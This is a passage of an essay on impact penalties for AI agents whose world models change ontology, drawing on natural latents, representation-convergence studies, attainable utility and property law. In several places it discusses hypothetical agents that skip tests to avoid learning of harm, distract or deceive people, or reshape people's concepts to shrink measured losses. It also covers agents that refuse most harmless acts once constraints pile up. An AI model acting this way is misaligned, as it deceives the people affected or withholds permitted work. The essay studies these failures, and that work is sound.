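The measure of change can fail even if every old value carries over correctly. A penalty that works well while the agent's model is coarse may stop distinguishing between acts once the model tracks individual particles, because practically every act disturbs practically every particle.

The robot on the riverbank earns 10 for a careful repair and 12 for a faster one that floods the village. Its model has 20 features, of which the careful repair changes 2 and the faster one changes 9. The penalty is a weight w times the share of features whose values differ from what they would be if the robot did nothing. The robot then learns to model the air as a million small parcels, each with its own feature, and any movement of its arm changes them all.

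| Weight and model | Do nothing | Careful repair | Faster repair | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 8, 20 features | 0 | 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 | 12 − 3.6 = 8.4 | Careful |
| w = 8, with the air | 0 | about 2 | about 4 | Faster |
| w = 20, 20 features | 0 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 12 − 9 = 3 | Careful |
| w = 20, with the air | 0 | about −10 | about −8 | Nothing |

With the heavier weight, the robot stops working, and its owner will notice. With the lighter one, it floods the village, even though it would have passed any test its owner gave it before it learned about the air.

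If N new features that every act changes join the original 20, the shares of features changed by the two repairs differ by only 7/(20 + N). With w = 8, the difference in penalty drops below the 2 points of extra reward once N reaches 9. A designer could prevent this by measuring change only in the original 20 features, but the robot would then ignore any important feature it discovers. Putting all the new features in one group with a small fixed weight would keep the penalty from saturating, but each of them would then add almost nothing to it.

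### Whether an agent gains by redescribing the world

If the score depends on the description, an agent may be able to raise its score by changing the description instead of the world. An agent that could choose its features based on the score they produce would combine gains and losses in a single feature, as the village's total catch did in the dam example.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, describes a design that prevents such a choice. His agent learns a model of its environment and calculates utility from the state of that model. Out of all candidate models q, it selects the one with the highest value of

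P(history given q) × prior probability of q,

where the history consists of all its actions and observations so far, and the prior favours short programs. Utility doesn't appear in this formula, so a flattering model has no advantage over an accurate one.

Hibbard's approach requires the designer to describe the important things in advance, for example with photographs of a person, and the agent to find a match in its learned model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or has to keep searching. The formula also scores two descriptions equally if they are equally short and fit the history equally well, such as a staircase light described by its two switches or by one switch and the lamp, so the choice between them is arbitrary, though not self-serving.

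The agent also influences its own history, since it can skip a test that would reveal the gas. No formula for choosing among models can make up for observations the agent never made. Whether it has a reason to skip the test depends on which measure it applies to the future. If it will later score its past conduct in whatever ontology it has then, it can gain by steering its own learning. If it judges future events by its present measure, steering its learning gains it nothing, because there will be just as much gas whether or not its later model has a feature for gas. Hibbard argues similarly that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their own utility functions. But an agent that relies on its present measure can only be as careful as its present ontology allows.

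A comment on TurnTrout's essay describes the same incentive when the model belongs to somebody else. If an AI has to preserve people's own estimates of how well they can achieve their goals, it has a reason to distract a driver who is heading for a cliff, because she will lower her estimate drastically if she thinks for another moment.

### Features that change during training

Today's learned models don't come with a list of features that a designer could read. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) surveys *world models*, learned systems that predict how their surroundings will change. What such a model retains depends on what developers trained it to do. A model can predict future observations well and still lack distinctions that matter for choosing an action. A model trained for control may discard much of what it observes, and Kim lists the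 game-playing program MuZero among the systems that keep only what bears on reward.

Kim concludes that a model isn't better merely because it preserves more information, which makes sense for an agent that only has a task to do. But further training on carrying boxes could remove the vase from a robot's model, since the vase doesn't affect whether the box arrives. Breaking the vase would then count as no change. To keep the vase in the model, the designer has to include it in what the training rewards, and so still has to think of it.

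In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly learned features appear and disappear in language models, though these aren't world models in Kim's sense. They examined two small models at seven points in training, using a *sparse autoencoder* to break each network's internal activity down into features that are each active on only a few inputs. They then matched features from consecutive points by how closely their responses to the same 20,000 pieces of text correlated, accepting only correlations of at least 0.5. A feature without a match counted as born or dead.

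Features appeared, disappeared and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. In the smaller model, only 43% of the features that responded most broadly at the 1% mark survived to the end of training, and only 0.6% of the narrowest group did. A designer who defined a baseline in terms of the features found at that point would later find most of them gone. It would be far safer to set the baseline late in training, when features change much more slowly.

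However, these births and deaths depend partly on the method. Stecher and colleagues pair each feature with at most one other, so a feature that splits in two appears at best as one survivor and one birth. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes matching features between separate autoencoders as error-prone, because autoencoders that start from different random numbers learn partly different features. Some apparent ontological shifts may therefore be artifacts of the method.

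*Learning to Read Out* instead fits one shared set of features to all the stages of training, so a feature keeps its number even if its role changes. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also learns a shared set for several stages. Such a set can serve as a translation map in both directions, but building it requires both the old model and the new one, so a developer who wants to carry a baseline through training should keep the earlier versions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which tracks features with a similar tool, warns against treating them as the ground truth about what a network has learned.

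### Up to the heavens

People have also had to carry baselines over when their ontology changed. For centuries, lawyers described a piece of land by its outline on the ground and repeated the maxim that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it, up to the heavens. In a comment on TurnTrout's essay, Kaj Sotala describes this as a two-dimensional ontology. The law gave ownership "an indefinite extent, upwards" because nobody needed to be more exact before aircraft existed.

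Aircraft made height a feature that mattered. During the Second World War, American military planes approaching an airfield in North Carolina passed about 25 metres above Thomas Lee Causby's farm. About 150 of his chickens flew into the walls in fright and died, and he had to give up the chicken business. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the government had taken something that belonged to him.

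A parcel on a two-dimensional map could become a three-dimensional possession in several ways:

| What the landowner had before aircraft | Flight at 10,000 metres | Flight at 25 metres |
|---|---|---|
| All the air above the land | A loss | A loss |
| None of the air | No loss | No loss |
| The air needed to use the land | No loss | A loss |

The top row is a literal translation of the maxim. It would have made every airline liable to every landowner along its routes, and the Court rejected it, saying that the doctrine "has no place in the modern world". An agent would get the middle row by re-anchoring, if it treated the air as unowned when the first planes arrived. It would also get that row by measuring change on the old map, since a low flight doesn't move any boundary on the ground.

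The Court chose something close to the bottom row. It held that landowners own at least as much of the space above the ground as they can occupy or use in connection with the land, and that flights low and frequent enough to interfere directly with that use take their property. Earlier practice couldn't have settled the matter, because landowners had long been able to object to a neighbour's overhanging roof, which fits both the top row and the bottom one. The Court decided between them by asking what owners need to live on their land and what the public needs to fly.

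## Whether any description has a claim to be the right one

The judges in Causby's case had a dispute in front of them and could ask what each side needed. An agent needs its features before any dispute arises, so its designer would like a general reason to prefer one description to another. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several such reasons.

### Natural properties

In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, however we choose to describe the world. A few are *perfectly natural*. Things that share a perfectly natural property really resemble each other, and a list of which things have which of these properties would describe the world completely and without repetition. Lewis expected physics to find them, and mass and charge are the usual examples. Other properties are less natural the longer their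 definitions are in perfectly natural terms. "Green" needs a long definition, and "grue" ranks lower because its definition contains those of both green and blue as well as a date. "Fridgeon" also ranks low, because its definition has to describe a fridge.

This breaks the symmetry between "green" and "grue", because definitions now start from physics rather than from the speaker's native language. But an agent that tracks only perfectly natural properties is back to counting particles, where practically every act disturbs practically everything. If it also tracks less natural properties and weights them by their naturalness, the mass of a boundary stone counts for more than its being a boundary stone. Ownership counts for less still, since a physical definition of it would have to describe courts, registers and the attitudes of a whole population. The ranking also doesn't help much with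 the staircase, because "the lamp is on" and "the switch is up" need definitions of about the same length.

One reply comes from Jonathan Schaffer, who argued in 2004 that the properties worth singling out come from every level of science, including biology and psychology, and not only from physics. Species and pains would then qualify, and perhaps money. But scientists single out a property because it explains something, and that doesn't make it worth preserving. For example, the number of cholera cases in a town explains a great deal, but an agent shouldn't try to keep it from falling.

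Lewis's own use of naturalness suggests a better reply. He thought it helps us interpret what people want. Someone's behaviour might fit a desire for a long life, but fit equally well a desire for a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants a life lasting an even number of weeks. We should attribute the first desire to her because it is more natural. In the same way, a robot that has to keep a door green shouldn't consider the possibility that its owner meant grue. This use of naturalness rules out perverse readings of the features people already care about, but it doesn't determine what those features are.

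### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from communication instead of metaphysics. They ask when one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the first agent's concepts, however much the two models differ. A *latent* is a variable that is not directly observed but that a model uses to explain observations. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that an agent can observe, and let Λ be a latent.

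- *Mediation* means that X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Anyone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁.
- *Redundancy* means that X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone. In symbols, Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* satisfies both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Temperature is redundant because you can measure nearly the same value from any reasonably large chunk of the gas. It also mediates because the molecules move chaotically, so once you know the temperature, the details of one chunk give you almost no further information about a distant chunk.

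The main theorem assumes that two agents, Alice and Bob, divide their observations into the same X₁ and X₂ and assign the same probabilities to them. It also assumes that each agent's latent mediates between X₁ and X₂ in that agent's own model. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Suppose Alice's latent is natural and Bob's latent has the value b. Given b, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But both equal Alice's latent, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. So each value of Bob's latent fixes one value of Alice's. For the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent then has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also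 use X₂, so Alice's latent has to be a function of X₂ as well, which is the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version of the theorem for conditions that hold only approximately, with errors measured in bits. In their example, Carol tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails came up more often in each. Someone who sees the second batch can almost always tell the result of the first, with 0.058 bits of uncertainty left on average. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can also tell which side came up more often in the first batch, with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left.

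Alice and Bob can also be the same agent before and after an ontological shift. If an old feature was a natural latent, and the new model makes the same predictions and explains how X₁ and X₂ are connected, the agent can work out the old feature from its new states and keep measuring change in the old terms. The theorem doesn't provide a map from an old baseline to a particular new state unless the new feature is also a natural latent, in which case each feature determines the other.

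### Titles and private wishes

Wentworth and Lorell don't apply their theorem to baselines, so the following application is not theirs. Suppose the land register, the deed and the bank's mortgage file all name the owner of a strip of land. Before reading any of them, you think two neighbours are equally likely to own it, so you have 1 bit of uncertainty. If each document is right 99% of the time and their errors are independent, reading any one of them reduces your uncertainty to 0.08 bits. The owner's identity is close to being a natural latent over the documents.

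Vera wants to be buried under her pear tree but has never told anyone. If you thought there was a 50% chance that she had such a wish, and what you can observe in the village lets you guess right only 60% of the time, 0.97 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty remain, so redundancy fails badly. Nothing guarantees that another agent's model of the village includes the wish, although felling the tree would be a serious loss to her.

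An agent that protected only natural latents would therefore guard public facts and neglect secrets and unusual tastes. One could reply that Vera only has to tell the robot and leave a letter with her lawyer, because several things would then carry the information. That reply seems right but limited, and it suggests using natural latents to decide what an agent can protect without asking people, and asking them about the rest.

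Even titles qualify only when the records agree. On Rügen, where titles had been blacked out and there were rival claimants, no single document determined the owner. The condition also depends on whether the documents agree, not on whether they are legally valid. If courts go by the register alone and the robot alters the register, the strip legally has a new owner even though the deed and the mortgage file still name the previous one.

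Often there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of some exact constraint that links them. The heights of two sisters have no exact natural latent, because they are correlated but knowing one height doesn't fix any fact about the other. Wentworth and Lorell say the interesting cases are usually approximate.

Where a natural latent exists, it can determine which information an agent should keep, but not how far apart two states are. Somebody at the top of the staircase can see the light and the top switch, and can work out from them how the bottom switch is set. Somebody at the bottom can work out the top switch in the same way. The complete state of the staircase is therefore a natural latent between the two views. Its four values can be labelled by the two switches or by the bottom switch and the light, and the theorem treats these labellings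 as equivalent because each determines the other. But flipping both switches changes two features under the first labelling and one under the second.

### Whether trained networks agree

If systems with different training ended up with the same features, a designer could adopt those. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that large networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and Wentworth and Lorell take this as a good sign. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that the ones that solved more tasks also represented images in more similar ways.

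They then compared vision models with language models, using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they listed the pictures that the vision model placed nearest to it and the captions that the language model placed nearest to its caption, then measured the overlap between the two lists on a scale from 0 to 1. Better language models scored higher, but the scores reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or just weak agreement. They also pointed out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". Ownership and debt are hard to photograph too, so vision models seem unlikely to converge on those.

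Later tests have narrowed the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can score higher by chance, partly because deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. They shuffled the pairs of pictures and captions to measure how much agreement arises by chance, then corrected the scores of 204 pairs of models. The correction reduced the correlation between agreement and language ability from 0.86 to 0.45 on a measure that compares the overall arrangement of the data, but left it near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. So the better models do agree more about which items are close together, but not about the distances between them. A penalty on change needs distances, because it depends on how far an outcome is from the baseline.

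Agreement about neighbours also depends on the size of the collection. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the collection from 1,024 captioned pictures to 15 million, the overlap between the networks' lists of ten neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, both networks may match a car with the only other car, but in a large one the vision network finds a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of network share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently. If so, two agents might both recognise vases and still disagree about whether a chipped vase is closer to a whole one or to a heap of shards.

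*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of this drop to the test, because ten neighbours among millions lie much closer to the original item than ten among a thousand. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement stays stable if the lists of neighbours grow in proportion to the collection, but they regard that as agreement about coarse structure only. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) is more favourable to the original hypothesis. Across 21 language models, including recent ones, general knowledge correlated with agreement with a vision model at 0.66 on clean, detailed captions and at 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions. The best pairs of vision and language models overlapped by a little over 0.3, while two models of the same kind reached about 0.5. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement.

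All these tests compare how whole networks arrange their inputs, but a designer needs a list of separate features, which sparse autoencoders can produce. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such lists are *canonical*, by which they mean unique, complete and made up of indivisible features. They compared eight autoencoders, with between 768 and 98,304 features each, for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and two for the newer Gemma 2 2B.

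When Leask and colleagues added features from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one, some of them improved the smaller one's reconstruction of the network's activity, so its own features had been incomplete. For example, the autoencoder with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the one with 768 had nothing like it. But features in the larger autoencoders could themselves be broken down. Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 features of one of them, and it explained about 55% of the variation among those features. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein down into science, fame, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E.

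They illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. A small autoencoder might learn three colours and three shapes, while a large one learns all nine combinations, because it can then describe each object with one active feature instead of two. An agent that counted every feature that switches on or off would get different answers from the two lists:

| Change | Three colours and three shapes | Nine combinations |
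|---|---|---|
| A blue square becomes a red square | 2 | 2 |
| A blue square becomes a red circle | 4 | 2 |

Leask and colleagues studied only two language models and no very large autoencoders, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend choosing the autoencoder size that suits the task. But Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found large differences even between autoencoders of the same size that started from different random numbers. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features from the language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them.

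*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) offers a partial defence. The features that do recur across autoencoders carry most of the useful information. The others lie within regions of the network's activity that also recur, but each autoencoder divides those regions along different axes, just as "hot, rainy, windy" and "hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan" are different ways to divide the same eight kinds of weather.

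Perfect agreement between networks wouldn't completely solve the designer's problem either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that finding similar structures inside different networks isn't enough to show what those structures represent. Even if every network had the same feature for gravel, that wouldn't be a reason to leave gravel where it is.

### What people can still achieve

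Alexander Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, argued in 2019 that impact isn't primarily about the state of the world. On his view, an event has a big impact on you if it changes how well you can achieve your goals. Your *attainable utility* for a goal is how well you could achieve it from your present situation. If V(s) is the expected utility you would get from situation s by doing your best, then

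impact = V(situation with the event) − V(situation without it).

Turner argues by elimination that our sense of impact doesn't depend directly on a description of the world. If it did, it would either change when the description changed or stay the same. If it changed, confusion about what the world consists of should also confuse our sense of impact. But Turner predicts that a $20,000 bonus would feel as big a deal as it does now even if you had no idea what anything was made of.

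If our sense of impact doesn't depend on how we describe the world, learning that everything consists of particles shouldn't change it. But some people react to that discovery by concluding that love can't exist, and Turner remembers a similar crisis in which he no longer knew what was a big deal. In his theory, a bonus matters because of what you can do with it, and learning about quarks doesn't change that. He explains the crises as periods when people are unsure whether anything is worth attaining. He adds that jumbling stars we can never reach would change the state of the universe enormously without mattering to us.

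The bonus example is weaker evidence than Turner suggests. Someone who forgets about atoms still has the concepts of money, employers and shops, so the description that matters for the bonus hasn't changed. The example counts against measuring impact in particles, but not against measuring it in institutions.

Still, attainable utility has an advantage over counting features, because it doesn't depend on how anyone labels the states. A woman who wants to see the steps loses nothing if somebody flips both switches. If somebody flips only one, she loses the moment it takes to flip it back. Both results hold whether the designer describes the staircase by two switches or by one switch and the lamp.

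*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* grants that an ontology has to be able to represent what you care about, but accepts any ontology that can. The designer must also choose how to describe the goals. For example, seeing the steps and saving electricity can be listed as one goal or as two. If the agent weighs losses more heavily than gains, merging goals matters just as merging features does.

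With Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, Turner had already built agents along these lines. In their design, the penalty for an act is

sum over i of |Q_i(act) − Q_i(null action)|,

where Q_i is how well the agent itself could achieve the auxiliary goal i if it took that action now and pursued the goal afterwards. In small test worlds, even randomly generated goals made the agent cautious. The method still relies on a list of states, and a random goal can't depend directly on anything the list leaves out.

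John Wentworth's question about the happiness of ghosts, in the comments on Turner's essay, points to a deeper difficulty. An AI could preserve the happiness that a believer *expects* to be able to bring about, but it could do that just as well by keeping her deceived. Or it could preserve the happiness she could *really* bring about, but no fact about the world determines what that would involve. Turner agreed that his formulas weren't good enough to use as an AI's objective. He said that his method is meant to avoid the problem by penalizing only behaviour that disempowers people catastrophically. This may be enough to prevent disasters, but it doesn't help a designer whose baseline should also register the loss of a footpath.

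Another reader objected that an AI can't measure people's attainable utility until it has learned their values and concepts in detail. Without that knowledge, the AI would either do nothing or make a lot of mistakes, but once it had the knowledge, its designer might no longer need a measure of impact. A third reader replied that measuring impact tolerates more error in this knowledge than choosing a goal to maximize does. Maximizing a slightly wrong goal could be catastrophic, whereas preserving people's ability to pursue slightly wrong goals probably preserves much of what they need for the right ones. For instance, if an AI keeps a road open for shoppers who don't exist, the doctor can still use it.

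Turner agreed with this reply, but added that his theory was meant to explain why people find things impactful and was not yet a proposal for what to build. He also said that the approach he found most promising wouldn't require learning values. The example of the tall robot and its high shelf shows the risk of measuring only what the machine itself can achieve.

### The concepts of the people affected

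In the same discussion, Kaj Sotala suggested that people form concepts because concepts help them get what they need. You treat a pile of money fifty steps away as within reach, whichever direction it is in. You treat it as out of reach whether it is on the Moon or at Alpha Centauri, so moving it from one to the other changes nothing for you. A designer could count two states as the same when the people affected have no reason to distinguish them. This would protect titles and footpaths but not fridgeons, without requiring a theory of which properties are natural.

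The obvious objection is that people don't share one set of concepts. For a long time, English law divided rivers into bed, banks and flowing water, with separate rights in each. The Māori tribes of New Zealand's Whanganui River regard it as an ancestor that nobody can divide. A 2017 New Zealand act recognises the river as a living whole, from the mountains to the sea, including its "metaphysical elements". Suppose an agent takes water from a headwater stream and returns the same amount, equally clean, further down. It may have changed very little in the older legal terms, but under the act's description it may have divided a living whole.

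If 25 of a village's 40 households think of the river as a water supply and 15 think of it as an ancestor, a vote on which description to use would leave the 15 with no protection for what matters most to them. It seems fairer to measure each person's gains and losses in her own terms and then combine the results. But then people can gain by making finer distinctions. Somebody who lists each of her hundred trees separately gets at least as much protection as a neighbour who lists one orchard, because splitting features never raises an act's score. The designer can prevent this by giving everyone the same total weight to distribute. However, a household that would lose its living would then count no more than one that would lose its view and cares about little else.

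Infants, animals and future people can't state their concepts, so somebody else has to choose the description for them. Under the New Zealand act, two guardians do this for the river, one nominated by the tribes and one by the government.

People also change their concepts. Sotala's example is an athlete who sees sport as part of who she is, becomes disabled, and eventually comes to care about other things. An agent that keeps using her old concepts will protect her access to a stadium she no longer visits. If the agent uses her current concepts and it caused her disability, it can wait until she has adjusted and then count a smaller loss. It could even speed up her adjustment. Similarly, an agent that wants to divert the river could first persuade the villagers that fishing doesn't matter.

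The natural safeguard is to use the concepts people would have had without the agent's influence. The athlete can then change her mind for her own reasons, but the agent gains nothing by changing it for her. Concepts then need a baseline too, so every difficulty in predicting a world without the agent also applies to them. Freezing everyone's concepts on the day the agent starts work would be easier, but after 20 years the agent would probably be protecting a village that no longer exists.

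### Several descriptions at once

If nobody can agree on one description, an agent could protect the status quo under several. The designer sets a limit on change for each description, and the agent may act only if it stays within every limit. For the riverbank, the village might allow the robot to shift up to 5 tonnes of gravel within one owner's land, but not to move boundary marks or alter register entries.

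| Repair | Gravel shifted (limit: 5 tonnes) | Boundary marks moved (limit: 0) | Register entries altered (limit: 0) | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 tonnes | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | no |

This method gives the robot an answer without anyone having to convert tonnes into register entries. It also detects the change when the agent at the dam kills all the fish but leaves the licences valid, as long as the list includes what the households can catch.

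However, each extra description can only make the agent stricter. Suppose each one wrongly forbids 10% of harmless acts, independently of the others. With ten descriptions, the agent refuses about 65% of harmless acts, and with 50 it refuses more than 99%. In practice the refusals would overlap, so these percentages would be lower, but they would still tend to rise as descriptions were added.

Two descriptions can also rank the same alternatives in opposite orders. In Miller's weather example, each alternative changes one predicate in one vocabulary and three in the other. An agent that judges each alternative by the larger count gets three for both, so it has no reason to prefer either.

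An agent that has to act cannot protect the status quo under every description. For any baseline, one possible description has a single feature, "everything is exactly as it is in the baseline". Any change makes that feature false, so an agent that must protect the status quo under every description can take only its null action. If the baseline is the starting state, even the null action fails, because the world changes by itself. Averaging over all descriptions, rather than requiring the agent to satisfy each one, doesn't help, since by Watanabe's theorem all changes then count equally.

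So the list has to be short, and somebody has to justify what is on it. The best candidates are probably the descriptions that the people affected already use and can give reasons for. When these descriptions conflict over an action, the agent can ask those people instead of choosing between them. The two owners of the riverbank might be happy for the robot to move the stone. New Zealand's act similarly keeps two descriptions in force. It recognises the river as an indivisible whole and also leaves existing private property rights in place, so officials who make decisions about the river have to take both into account.
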